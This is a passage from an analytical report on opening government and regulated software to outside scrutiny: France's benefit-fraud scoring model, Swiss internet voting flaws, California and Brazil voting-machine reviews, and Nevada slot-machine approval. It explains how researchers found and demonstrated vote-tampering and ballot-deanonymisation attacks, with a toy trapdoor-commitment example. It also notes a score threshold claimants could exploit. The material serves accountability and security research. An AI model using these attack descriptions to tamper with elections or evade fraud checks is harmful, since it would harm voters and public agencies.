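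That same month, CNAF's statisticians produced evidence that could not have come from the code. They compared two groups with all claimants in 2024: the households with the highest scores, and those that inspectors checked because of their scores. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the organisations, and the organisations filed it in court in December. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes these figures for the 2018 model.

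| Household | Share of all claimants | Share of the top 5 percent of scores | Share of checks prompted by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receives benefit for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

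Single mothers' share of these checks was thus more than three times their share of claimants. CNAF told the court in January 2026 that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The organisations answered that the study covered every claimant, so a skewed sample could not explain the results. They are right about the sample, but the table measures whom CNAF checks and does not show whether the single mothers it checks are less likely than other people to have been overpaid.

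The organisations say that higher error rates would not justify the targeting. They argue that poor people make more mistakes because the state has attached more complicated rules to their benefits, and that the state should not then use those mistakes as a reason to inspect them. The hardest question in the case is whether an agency may concentrate intrusive checks on people whose main risk factor is a complicated benefit. The judges have to decide this even if the score is accurate, and neither the code nor better data can settle it.

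### A new model in the open, the old one closed

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of the model it had just put into service. The model calculates two scores, each with its own set of weights, because France has started to fill in claimants' income declarations for them. One score uses 17 variables and covers the months before this change, and the other uses 11 and covers the months after it. The program then combines the scores, weighting each by the number of months it covers.

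CNAF left sex, nationality, address, past checks and nearly all data on behaviour, including emails and logins, out of the redesigned model. It considered including disability benefits as a factor but dropped them when they did not pass its statistical selection. The agency attributes the redesign to changes in benefit rules and a new ethics policy, so it's hard to know how much the earlier disclosures contributed. But it says that, because of the debate over the 2018 model, it will watch for effects on students and self-employed people.

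The October study also covered the new model, which no longer uses nationality. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports that households in which the claimant or their partner came from outside the EU were still over-represented among the highest scores, as were single parents. Other variables, such as benefits and income, can produce a difference between nationalities even when nationality is not in the code.

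The organisations used the publication in their brief of 30 January. They listed the new coefficients and argued that, even if the score had been lawful before, it no longer was. They also noted that the program raises the score for children who are students or inactive only if they are over 16, a detail missing from CNAF's explanatory note.

CNAF also published a threshold that could help claimants hide earnings. In the later set of weights, the odds ratio is 2.9 for claimants who have lowered their pre-filled income in at least two quarterly declarations, by an average of more than €150 a month, if a specialist unit has not verified the corrections. A claimant could avoid this weighting by keeping the average reduction below €150 a month. CNAF evidently accepted this risk, which makes its earlier insistence on secrecy less persuasive.

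On 20 January, five days after putting its new code online, CNAF again told the court that the disputed 2018 code had to remain secret, without mentioning the publication. The 2018 model may contain behavioural variables that are easier to manipulate than those in its successor, but CNAF no longer used it to choose whom to inspect. CADA had advised in 2022 that CNAF should release superseded versions, which now included the 2018 model. La Quadrature requested the 2018 code on 28 January, and CNAF had not replied when the organisations filed their brief two days later.

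They had already asked the judges to order CNAF to produce the 2018 code and its odds ratios, and to resolve any doubt in their favour if the agency refused. In its announcement of the ten new plaintiffs, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said written arguments would close at the end of January and that it expected a hearing in the spring.

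## Internet voting in Switzerland

By 2019, Swiss law required the supplier of an internet voting system to publish its source code before a canton could offer the system to all its voters.

The cantons organise Swiss votes, and the federal government authorises each online trial. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) counted more than 300 such trials in 15 cantons since 2004. Federal rules capped the share of voters who could take part. To lift the cap, a canton needed a system with complete verifiability, meaning that voters and auditors can detect a changed vote. The system's code had to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet". Anyone could examine, modify, compile and run it for non-commercial purposes, and publish studies of it.

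On 7 February 2019, Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, released the code of its new system, sVote 2.1, which the Spanish firm Scytl had written. Readers first had to accept an access agreement that was much narrower than the rule. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) quotes a clause that barred readers from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it, so each further exchange restarted the wait.

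Copies of the code soon appeared on other websites. On 22 February, Scytl (2019) announced that it would answer only comments made through the official channel. It said that critics elsewhere had mostly misunderstood the cryptography and that nobody had found a vulnerability in it. On 12 March, researchers published a critical vulnerability in the cryptography.

### How sVote was supposed to expose cheating

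An sVote user received a sheet by post that listed a secret code for each possible answer. After she voted online, the website showed her the codes for the answers the server had recorded. If malware on her laptop had changed her yes to a no, the code on the screen would not match the one printed beside "yes". Specialists call this check individual verifiability.

In the Swiss system, four servers take turns shuffling and re-encrypting the votes before anyone decrypts them, so that nobody can trace a vote back to a voter. A dishonest server could use the shuffle to replace some votes, so each server must produce a mathematical proof that the votes coming out are the same ones that went in, and auditors check these proofs. This safeguard, called universal verifiability, was supposed to work even if only one server was honest.

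The proof must not reveal the new order, because that would let the auditors trace votes too. So the server first publishes a commitment to the order. A commitment hides a value that the server can reveal later but must not be able to change. The server then has to answer a random challenge consistently with the order it committed to. If it has replaced votes, it should fail, because it fixed the order before it knew the challenge.

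### An envelope with two different contents

A toy version shows how this can go wrong. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder. There are two public numbers, g = 2 and h = 8. To commit to a value m, the server picks a random number r and publishes C:

```
C = g^m × h^r   (mod 23)
```

Suppose the server commits to 4 and picks 5 as its random number. Then 2^4 is 16, and 8^5 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. Multiplying the two 16s gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, so the server publishes 3. To open the commitment, it reveals the 4 and the 5, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

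But 8 is 2^3. A server operator who knows this can write the commitment as 2^(m + 3r), so any two pairs with the same m + 3r give the same result. For the original pair, 4 + 3 × 5 is 19. For a value of 7 and a random number of 4, 7 + 3 × 4 is also 19. The operator can therefore claim to have committed to 7 all along. An auditor who checks will find that 2^7 leaves a remainder of 13, 8^4 leaves a remainder of 2, and their product, 26, leaves a remainder of 3.

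With numbers this small, anyone can find the hidden 3 by trying successive powers of 2. sVote used numbers of more than 600 digits, which are too large for trial and error. The commitment was therefore safe as long as nobody knew the exponent that linked the public numbers.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that sVote created these numbers by choosing a random exponent and raising g to that power. The program therefore had the secret exponent when it made each number, and auditors could not tell whether the server had kept it. A safer program calculates each number by applying a hash function to something public, such as the name of the election. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that the number was not made from a chosen exponent.

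In the researchers' example, a dishonest server handles four votes, two for candidate A, one for candidate B and one for someone else. It has access to the contents of the first three. The server replaces one of A's votes with a copy of B's, so B wins by two votes to one. It then opens its commitments to whatever values make its answers fit, and the proof passes. The researchers published fake proofs so that others could test them with the checking software.

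For this attack, the server needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt their votes. It might get them from infected devices or a weak random number generator. A second version of the attack doesn't need these random numbers, but it works only if the election's public numbers have certain properties, which a cheater could arrange in advance.

Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would need control of the company's secured computers and help from several insiders. That makes an attack less likely, but the proofs were meant to catch insiders. On the day the researchers published, the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) said that the system did not comply with the ordinance.

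Like the Telnet bug, this flaw would not have been found by black-box testing, because h looks equally random however a program generates it. To find it, outsiders needed either the code or the technical specification, which described the same unsafe method, and Swiss Post had released both.

### Votes that could be spoiled

By the end of March, Lewis and her colleagues had reported two more critical flaws, both caused by the same mistake. In many of sVote's proofs, the program calculates its own challenge by hashing its data. This is safe only if the hash covers the whole claim that the program is proving. sVote left out parts of the claim, so a cheat could calculate the challenge first and then choose an encrypted vote to suit it.

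During the count, a server could use this flaw to turn selected votes into nonsense and produce a false proof that it had decrypted them correctly. On a voter's own device, malware could send a nonsense vote while the voter still received all the right codes. The attacks the researchers demonstrated could not turn a yes into a no, but spoiling enough votes on one side can change a result.

The flaw on the voter's device was the most urgent, because it was also in the version that Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau had used in real votes since 2016. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) ruled out past manipulation on the grounds that invalid votes would have shown up at decryption. Haines and colleagues agree that someone would probably have noticed nonsense votes in the new system. But they add that its official audit would still have passed, and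 that investigators who did not know about the flaw would have struggled to find the culprit without exposing how people had voted.

The team also described a weakness whose importance remained in dispute. The voter's device proved that the product of her codes was correct, but not that each code was. Malware could therefore change her answer to an important question and shift the mismatch to a minor one, and she would miss it if she checked only the code for the important question. The team had read just a small fraction of the code.

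Scytl built sVote around zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues recommend, but implemented them incorrectly. An agency that uses such proofs still has to let outsiders inspect the software that makes and checks them.

### Who deserves the credit

Lewis, Pereira and Teague had not signed the access agreement, so they worked from an unofficial copy and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Thomas Haines, a cryptographer in Norway who later joined them as a co-author, and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences found the shuffle flaw independently, so qualified people who could read the code did not need exceptional luck to find it.

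The researchers nevertheless credit the ordinance for their findings, which is reasonable because it made Swiss Post put the code online, where people could copy it. The agreement did not help, since the team could publish promptly only because they had not signed it. The Chancellery told Swiss Post to review its access conditions. Swiss Post paid the team part of a reward anyway, and Lewis's organisation received 2,500 francs, according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*.

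### What the auditors missed, and what Scytl knew

The code that Swiss Post published had already passed certification. The cryptographers Basin and Capkun had also audited the system's mathematical models and proofs in 2017. In *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs* (2017), they report that they found five failures to meet federal requirements and that the proofs conformed after Swiss Post and Scytl revised the documents.

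An audit of this kind can be competent and still miss a flaw in the program. Scytl's 2018 security proof assumed that the shuffle proof was sound. Even if every later step was correct, the conclusion would be worthless if the program generated h in an unsafe way. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's 2020 report still concluded that the existing control and certification processes had failed to detect the flaws and were not effective enough.

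Swiss Post and Scytl disagreed about whether the shuffle error had already been known. Swiss Post said the error had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. On 14 March 2019, Scytl rejected this as a misinterpretation. It had told Tech Monitor (2019) that a safe method was already in the system but "had not been activated".

The specification described the unsafe method. Haines and colleagues write that the code was so convoluted that, as far as they know, none of the official audits noticed that the safe method was unused. The safe method's presence in the code suggests that some programmer understood the danger. It does not show that anyone warned Scytl that sVote was still exposed, and the companies' statements do not settle whether anyone did. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, though they pointed out that a clever saboteur would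 choose one that looked like an accident.

### The same weakness in Australia

Scytl also supplied iVote, the online voting system that New South Wales used in its March 2019 state election. The state did not require public review of the code. iVote had one of the weaknesses that researchers had found in the Swiss code, and Scytl supplied a patch. Scytl says that the weakness became known before the election, while Open Privacy says that the emergency patch was applied during it. Scytl's *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released* reports that more than 230,000 people voted through the system.

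Haines and colleagues believe that, without the Swiss rule, the weakness would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election. This can't be tested, but iVote still had the flaw within days of the vote. The access agreement could have delayed a public warning until after the election. If the researchers had signed it and last written to Swiss Post about the shuffle flaw on 12 March, they would have had to wait until 26 April to publish. Scytl could still have patched iVote privately, but voters would have had to trust it to do so.

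The team also searched other published voting software for the shuffle mistake and found it in several libraries, including a student's extension to a library from Bern. They knew of no real election that had used the unsafe part of the Bern library, but changing about three lines would have switched most systems built on it to the unsafe version.

### Withdrawal, rebuilding and a stricter rule

On 29 March 2019 Swiss Post withdrew its system from the votes of 19 May, and in July it abandoned the older version for good. Experts whom the Chancellery had asked to review that version had found further vulnerabilities. Geneva switched off the only other system in June, largely because it had already decided that it could not justify the expense of developing it alone. Swiss voters, including citizens abroad who had relied on online voting, could then no longer vote online, a loss that disclosure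 only partly caused.

Swiss Post bought the rights to the code from Scytl, continued developing it in-house and began publishing a revised system in 2021. That March, outside researchers reported that the system checked whether a message carried a valid signature but not whose signature it was, so one server could impersonate another. Swiss Post blocked the attack by having people check the certificates by hand. In July 2021 the Chancellery commissioned independent examinations, and the first reports followed in April 2022. Swissinfo reported in *Experts say Swiss e-vote system is improved, but not perfect* that the examiners saw significant progress but still found flaws.

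Under rules in force since 1 July 2022, every online voting system needs complete verifiability, published code and an independent examination, regardless of how few people use it. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022) also fixes the main weakness of the 2019 release. Suppliers must publish in good time and cannot require registration. They can still ask researchers to report flaws promptly and to hold back publication until a set date, but they cannot sue a researcher for publishing early, because they can take legal action only against people who use the code commercially or put it into productive use.

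The Swiss Federal Chancellery's ordinance also requires publication of material that a requirement to publish source code alone would not cover: the relevant parameter files, instructions for building and running the system, and evidence that the compiled software matches the published source code.

Under the old rules, cantons were responsible for arranging independent checks, but the Federal Chancellery now commissions the examiners. In the United States, voting machine manufacturers pay the laboratories that certify their products. According to the Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, the examiners look at the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and operations, and resistance to intrusion. The Chancellery published reports on ten occasions between April 2022 and May 2026. Cantons must also offer a permanent bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report genuine flaws.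 Online voting trials resumed in 2023.

### What does it mean when testers find nothing critical?

Besides the bounty, Swiss Post runs public intrusion tests, in which it invites hackers to attack a copy of the system for a few weeks. The results of four of these tests look reassuring.

| Exercise | Reports | Confirmed | Most serious rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion test, February to March 2019 | 173 | 16 | "Best practice", the lowest level |
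| Standing bounty, July to September 2025 | 103 | 5, with 14 still under review | Low |
| Commissioned security test, March 2026 | Does not apply | 1 | Low |
| Intrusion test, July 2026 | 85 | 6 | High |

The 2019 public intrusion test missed critical flaws in sVote, so the results of the other tests should be read with caution. About 3,200 people signed up to attack the system, and none of them broke into the ballot box or changed a vote. During the same weeks, a handful of researchers who took no part in the test found three critical flaws by reading the code. The test participants tried to break in from outside, while the researchers checked whether an insider could cheat undetected. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* acknowledges that the rules forbade some attacks linked to relevant risks, because there were better ways to control those risks.

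The July 2026 test was larger than the one in 2025. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports traffic from 5,479 internet addresses in 107 countries and rewards of around 38,000 francs. Swiss Post also gave 20 selected testers extra ways to examine the system. The test was useful because it found one fault rated high, which could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten votes already cast. The address count does not show how many people visited the site, or how many of them understood shuffle proofs or spent more than an hour there.

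The commissioned test had fewer people but much better access. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026), which the Chancellery published in May, describes 15 days of work with the full source code, documentation and a test environment. The engineers never compromised the secrecy or integrity of a vote, but they found that a program used by election staff inserted a network setting directly into a system command. A malicious operator could type extra commands into that field and block chosen voting cards, preventing their holders from voting online. The engineers noticed this while building the system on their own computers, which the published code allowed them to do. Their test excluded attempts to overload the system or deceive its staff.

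The bounty costs little and can catch faults that arise between examinations. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists rewards of €4,500 for the quarter. One of the five accepted reports was about an access token, a kind of password, that the company had accidentally left in a published build script. Publishing the script created this risk, which shows that developers can forget to remove secrets even from code they expect others to read. Outsiders could not reach the system that the token opened, and Swiss Post found no evidence of misuse.

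None of the accepted reports that quarter was about the cryptography. That could mean the cryptography is sound, or that few people capable of breaking it were looking. Swiss Post and the company that manages the bounty decide which reports to accept, and they rejected 84 of the 103. Many bug bounties attract poor reports, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove bias, but the public has to trust Swiss Post to sort the reports fairly.

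The more likely a test is to catch a serious flaw, the more a clean result should reassure voters. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of containing such a flaw. If the test would catch half of such flaws, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11 percent. If it would catch only one in twenty, because the testers mostly look elsewhere, the chance falls to just over 19 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured what share of serious flaws the Swiss tests catch. Swiss Post could estimate it by planting a few known flaws in a test copy and counting how many the testers report.

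The best reason to trust the present system more than sVote is that commissioned specialists have repeatedly examined its cryptographic protocol, deliberately checking the areas where the 2019 flaws were. The code is also published, so other people can check it. A new release can still introduce a mistake, and the March 2026 security test covered only version 1.5.3.2.

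## Voting machine inspections in the United States and Brazil

No American law gave the public the right to read voting machines' code, a right that Swiss rules later granted for online voting. Instead, private laboratories paid by the manufacturers examined the machines. In 2007 California sent its own researchers to examine three systems that had passed the laboratories' tests. In Brazil, the electoral court supplies all the machines and invites outside teams to attack them for a few days under rules it sets.

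### Certification before 2007

American counties bought touchscreens and optical scanners in large numbers after the disputed presidential count in Florida in 2000. A manufacturer that wanted to sell in California needed a federal certificate as well as the state's approval. For the certificate it hired an "independent testing authority", an accredited laboratory that compared the system with federal standards from 2002. (Makers of slot machines hire laboratories on similar terms.)

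Few outsiders could check the laboratories' work. *Are Your Votes Really Counted?* (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008) repeats the computer scientist David Wagner's complaints to Congress that the laboratories had a conflict of interest, generally kept their reports from the public, and mostly tested whether a system worked in ordinary use, with no substantial security testing. Wagner also complained that there was no clear way to decertify a system that failed, and that recertification took so long that manufacturers were slow to fix known flaws.

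*Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) reports that when states asked for an independent review, manufacturers often replied that the code was confidential. One early critique, *Analysis of an electronic voting system*, was possible only because Diebold's code had turned up on a company file server. In 2006, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) reviewed part of Diebold's code for California, partly because testing laboratories had not thoroughly examined the scripts that ran on Diebold's machines. In January 2007, *The New York Times* reported that federal officials had temporarily barred Ciber, the laboratory that tested most of the country's voting software, from approving new machines. Ciber could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

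### No access, no approval

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state that month, having promised to overhaul the state's voting technology. State law let her withdraw approval from any system she found defective or unacceptable. A manufacturer that refused to cooperate with a review could therefore lose one of its largest markets. But a withdrawal could not affect an election held within six months. California had moved its presidential primary to 5 February 2008, so Bowen had to decide by 3 August 2007.

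Her Top-to-Bottom Review covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The 43 counties that used these systems had 9 million registered voters, according to UCSB, whose researchers attacked the Sequoia machines. Matt Bishop and David Wagner, of the University of California, led 42 researchers. For each system, one team read the source code, a "red team" attacked the machines, and a third team studied the documentation, including the laboratories' reports. Another group tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

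The Sequoia code team received more than 800,000 lines of code on 7 June and had to report by 20 July. In *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*, Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) estimate that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour at best, so one person would need at least 8,000 hours to read it all. The team's eight members, working forty-hour weeks, had about 1,900 hours in total. They concentrated on the parts that mattered most for security and warned that they would probably have missed a hidden back door.

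The code team worked in a locked, windowless room in Berkeley with an alarm, a safe and no internet connection, and destroyed its copies of the code at the end. The voting machines were in Sacramento, mainly for the red teams. The code team did not receive everything it needed to compile the system, and it did not check that the code matched the software on California's machines.

### What the code showed

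Sequoia's touchscreen machine saved its votes on a removable cartridge, which a poll worker took to the county office. To protect against forgery, the machine was supposed to calculate a short authentication code from the votes and a secret key. The office computer could repeat the calculation to check the code, and a forger without the key could not produce the right one. Blaze and his team found that the routine for calculating the code took the key as an input but appeared to ignore it. Anyone who knew the formula could therefore change the votes and calculate a matching code.

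The flaw was invisible in ordinary use because the machine and the office both left out the key, so their results always matched. Reading the code exposed it, but a laboratory could also have found it by running the routine with two different keys and seeing the same result. Blaze and colleagues say that a single run against standard test data would have been enough.

Diebold's machine had a problem with ballot secrecy. According to Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, it stored votes in the order people cast them, with a time stamp on each. It also gave each vote a random-looking identifier, but officials knew the seed, the generator's starting number. Because the same seed always produces the same sequence, officials could have worked out the order from the identifiers too. Anybody who could open the file of votes would have seen the time stamps without reading any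 code, but the link between the identifiers and the seed was much harder to spot that way.

Hart's machine shuffled its votes, but its audit log listed a checksum for each vote in the original order. A checksum here is a short number calculated from the vote record. An official with a list of the order in which people had voted could calculate a shuffled vote's checksum, find it in the log, and work out who had cast the vote. Someone studying the log might have guessed what the numbers were, but the source code made it clear that they were checksums of the votes.

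The code teams also found that an attacker could spread malicious software from one machine to a whole county. After an election, workers connected each Hart machine to a county computer, which could replace the machine's software without proving it was authorized. An infected voting machine could exploit flaws in the county computer to take control of it, and the computer could then infect every machine that workers connected later. Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues tested parts of this attack but ran out of time to test it from start to finish (*Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, 2007).

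### What the attackers did without it

The red team that tested Sequoia's system had actual machines from 12 June to 10 July. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues describe in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* how they put a malformed election file on a results cartridge. When the touchscreen machine loaded the file, a bug let them replace the machine's software with theirs. Their version could detect when officials had put the machine in test mode, so it could count correctly during the test and cheat during the election.

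They also found a working interpreter for a scripting language. The laboratory had certified the system even though the 2002 standards prohibited such interpreters except under certain security conditions. One of the interpreter's commands could reset a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof.

Vigna and colleagues state that none of their attacks required the source code. They extracted the compiled program from a machine, analysed it and patched in their own instructions. This is credible evidence that an attacker can manage without the code. However, the red team worked closely with the code team, so it is unclear how much the red team would have found alone. In a later paper, Balzarotti and colleagues, from the same red team, acknowledge that having the code saves work.

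Both the red team and the code reviewers in Berkeley concluded that somebody could forge a results cartridge. Only the red team could demonstrate an attack on a real machine, but reading the code showed how extensive the flaws were. The reviewers found no case in which Sequoia's cryptography served its purpose, and they doubted that fixing individual bugs would make the system secure. In *California voting systems code review now released*, Blaze (2007) was struck by how ordinary the mistakes were and could not explain how any of the three systems had passed certification.

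The results probably understate the problems. According to Freedom to Tinker's *California Study*, the team that attacked the Diebold and Hart machines believed it was close to finding several more flaws when it had to stop and write its reports. Some documents arrived only on 13 July, too late for the red teams, and some useful software never arrived. Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, warned that a manufacturer could exploit such a schedule by holding back its worst code until the reviewers ran out of time.

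### Would election procedures have stopped the attacks?

The manufacturers objected that the researchers had tested the machines outside the conditions of a real election. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) compared the tests to robbing a bank after someone had removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. It said that election officials would use seals and cameras, test a sample of machines and check the paper record that each voter saw. It claimed that these measures would prevent or detect every attack in the red team's report.

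Sequoia was right that the review did not measure the chance of a stolen election. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that the red teams deliberately made no assumptions about protective procedures. The code team did not study county practices, and it acknowledged that some flaws might not matter in a county with strict controls.

But the reviewers had good answers about the safeguards that Sequoia relied on. Machines often spent a week or more before an election in a school gym or an official's garage. A seal helps only if somebody checks it, and an attacker who buys the same tape can replace it without being noticed unless the checker also compares serial numbers. Sequoia said the red team's machines lacked the seals that officials would normally add, but the team said it had easily bypassed protections that Sequoia's own representatives had set up.

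California's sample tests could also miss tampering. On election day, officials set aside some machines and cast practice votes on them, which would not reveal tampering with other machines after they reached the polling places. The paper record was a stronger defence, but the machine controlled the printer. Malicious software could print the wrong choice and, if the voter noticed, let her correct it and then print correctly for a while. Sequoia insisted that voters check the paper, but Balzarotti and colleagues cite experiments in which voters seldom did so carefully.

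A year before the review, consultants for Alameda County had examined the same Sequoia system and reported some of the same weaknesses, including fixed encryption keys. They still called the system "inherently secure" because its polling-place machines did not run a publicly available operating system that attackers could obtain and study. Vigna and colleagues found that the machine's proprietary operating system made their attack easier to develop, because its simple memory layout was easy to predict. The consultants also said that the county's network security and procedures would address the remaining weaknesses. But procedures are a poor substitute for fixing flaws such as an authentication routine that does not use its key, because they have to work perfectly in thousands of polling places.

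### What California changed

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. She allowed only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine in each polling place on election day, to serve voters with disabilities, and required officials to count all of its votes by hand from the paper record. The manufacturers had to pay for the extra audits. EFF, a digital rights group, lists other conditions, such as reinstalling the software from certified copies and changing default passwords. Hart's machines faced lighter audits, and she did not limit how many could be used.

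Bowen also withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus, the system Los Angeles County used, because its manufacturer, ES&S, had not complied with the review. ES&S then submitted to testing. atsec's *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007) covers six days of work in early October. Bowen gave the system conditional approval on 2 January 2008, just in time for the primary. The threat of losing approval worked on a company that had stayed out of the review, but it did much less to make participating companies deliver material on time.

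The researchers put file names, line numbers and other sensitive details in confidential annexes, so the published reports did not give attackers complete instructions. Other states could read those reports, but California's conditions did not bind them. Ohio commissioned its own review, which found similar flaws in an ES&S system in December 2007. Georgia kept using Diebold touchscreens until 2019, when a federal judge barred their use after that year. Harris County in Texas, which includes Houston, still used Hart's eSlate machines in November 2020. For more than a decade, both places kept the same families of machine that California had tested, though not necessarily the same versions.

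### Brazil's timed tests

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections, manages the voting software and organises public tests of it. Its machines do not print a paper record for voters to check, so the public depends heavily on the software. At the first public test, in 2009, participants did not see the source code. Before the second, in March 2012, the court let participants read the code on its own computers. They then had three days to carry out attacks that the court had approved in advance.

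Diego Aranha, a cryptographer then at the University of Brasília, led a team that tried to break ballot secrecy. Each machine saved its votes in a shuffled file, which political parties could obtain after the election. Aranha's team learned how the shuffle worked through a simple text search of the code for the name of a standard random number function. The program used the time, in whole seconds, as its seed, and the machine printed that same time on a public report at the start of voting.

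Anyone with the file and the report could therefore rerun the shuffle and undo it. In a mock election, the team put 474 of 475 votes back in order. An observer who had noted the order in which people voted could have matched names to votes. The mistake was essentially the same as Diebold's, except that in Brazil the seed was public. As with the Telnet bug, the output looked random, so the mistake was far easier to find with the code.

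The court scored the attack at 0.0313 on a scale that went up to 400. Its formula considered test conditions, such as how long an attack took and how much help it needed, and evidently had little to do with how badly the attack damaged ballot secrecy. The court changed the shuffle. In their published analysis, Aranha and his colleagues also warned that the machines shared encryption keys and that keys were in the source code, but they had not had time to build an attack on the software itself.

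Aranha returned with a new team in late 2017 for a test that lasted less than a week. The software still contained the key that protected the memory cards used to install it, and every machine used the same key. The team decrypted a card and found two program libraries that lacked the digital signatures meant to reveal tampering. It changed these libraries to run its own code on a voting machine. The team altered the machine's log, put its own text on the voter's screen and broke the protection of ballot secrecy.

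The team was trying to change votes when time ran out. The court could therefore truthfully say that nobody had altered a result, but the researchers already controlled software that ran during voting. A few more days might well have shown whether they could change votes. The court fixed the flaws and invited the team back in May 2018 to check the repairs, five months before the general election.

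Aranha's results suggest that short tests favour flaws that a team can spot quickly and turn into a demonstration, as happened with the bad shuffle in 2012. The shared keys were also visible that year, but no team showed the court a working attack based on them until 2017. A California code team could report a weakness without attacking a machine, whereas Brazil's tests focused mainly on attacks that succeeded before the deadline. Since 2021 the court has opened its code to political parties, universities and other approved bodies a year before an election, up from six months, though it still sets the terms of access.

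### Federal certification in 2026

The US Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, took over certification in 2007. It accredits the laboratories and publishes their test plans and reports, so outsiders can now see what a laboratory says it tested. Manufacturers still pay the laboratories, and the code remains confidential.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission adopted its current voting system guidelines, version 2.0, in February 2021. They require that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result, which in practice usually means that voters need a paper record they can check. This protects elections better than relying on a laboratory to find every bug. But the first system to pass under these guidelines, made by Hart, did so only in July 2025, and every earlier federal certificate was issued under an older version.

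Independent experts have more access to voting machines than they did in 2007, but they still have no general right to see the code. Some states hire their own testers. Freeman, Craft, and McGregor Group (2014) describe a five-day attack by three contractors on a Dominion system, after which the developers changed its configuration. Since 2016 an exemption in federal copyright law has protected many researchers who test voting machines they have lawfully acquired, and hackers have examined second-hand machines at an annual conference in Las Vegas. In 2023 three manufacturers let selected researchers test newer equipment at an event organised by the industry.

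The most thorough recent examination came out of a lawsuit over Georgia's voting system. The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, who had read Diebold's code for California in 2007, got twelve weeks with a Dominion touchscreen that marks paper ballots. He did not have the source code, but he and a colleague found ways to install malicious software on the machine. In June 2022, the federal cybersecurity agency issued an advisory confirming vulnerabilities. The court kept the researchers' full report sealed until June 2023. That month, Georgia officials said they would not install Dominion's updated software until after the 2024 elections.

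## Gambling machine inspections

Slot machine makers, like American voting machine makers, choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. But a Nevada casino may offer only the exact version of a program that the state has approved, and state agents can check the machines on its floor against that version. Players can't check for themselves, because a run of losses on a rigged machine looks much like bad luck.

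### How Nevada approves a machine

The state's Gaming Control Board inspects and investigates, while its Gaming Commission makes the rules and decides disciplinary cases. Before 2012, the Board's own laboratory tested new games. Since then, manufacturers have hired private laboratories that the state registers. According to an article on the website of BMM, a testing company, the official who introduced the change said the Board's staff would oversee these laboratories.

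The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) describe the usual approval process for a new machine.

1. A licensed manufacturer gives a laboratory the source code, the documents and a machine to test. The laboratory pays special attention to the random number generator, which supplies the numbers that decide each game. Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2016) describes a review that combines reading the generator's code with statistical tests of its output.
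2. The laboratory signs a certificate under penalty of perjury. It must confirm that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production version, which is the build match that the Sequoia code team in California did not check. It also lists a digital fingerprint for each file.
3. The manufacturer applies to the Board, with a deposit of at least $13,000. It sends technical descriptions, pictures of the reels and help screens, and the mathematics behind every table of prizes.
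4. Board staff check the application and the certificate, at $200 an hour. They can demand two working machines and take them apart. In practice they lean on the laboratory. Under guidelines that took effect in July 2024, the law firm Lewis Roca reports, the Board relies on laboratory results "to the fullest extent possible".
5. The Board's chair may order a trial of up to 180 days in a casino. A machine can skip the trial if at least ten copies have already run for 30 days somewhere with similar standards.
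6. The manufacturer certifies, again under penalty of perjury, that the Board's written explanation of the machine is correct. The chair then approves or refuses it, or refers it to the full Board and the Commission.

Any later change to the software that decides wins and losses needs a fresh approval.

The mathematics in step 3 lets the Board check the payback, which is the share of all money wagered that a machine returns in the long run. Suppose a one-coin game pays 50 coins with a probability of 1 in 100 and three coins with a probability of 1 in 10. Its payback is 50/100 + 3/10, or 80 percent. Nevada requires at least 75 percent for every wager the machine offers.

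### What a fingerprint can catch

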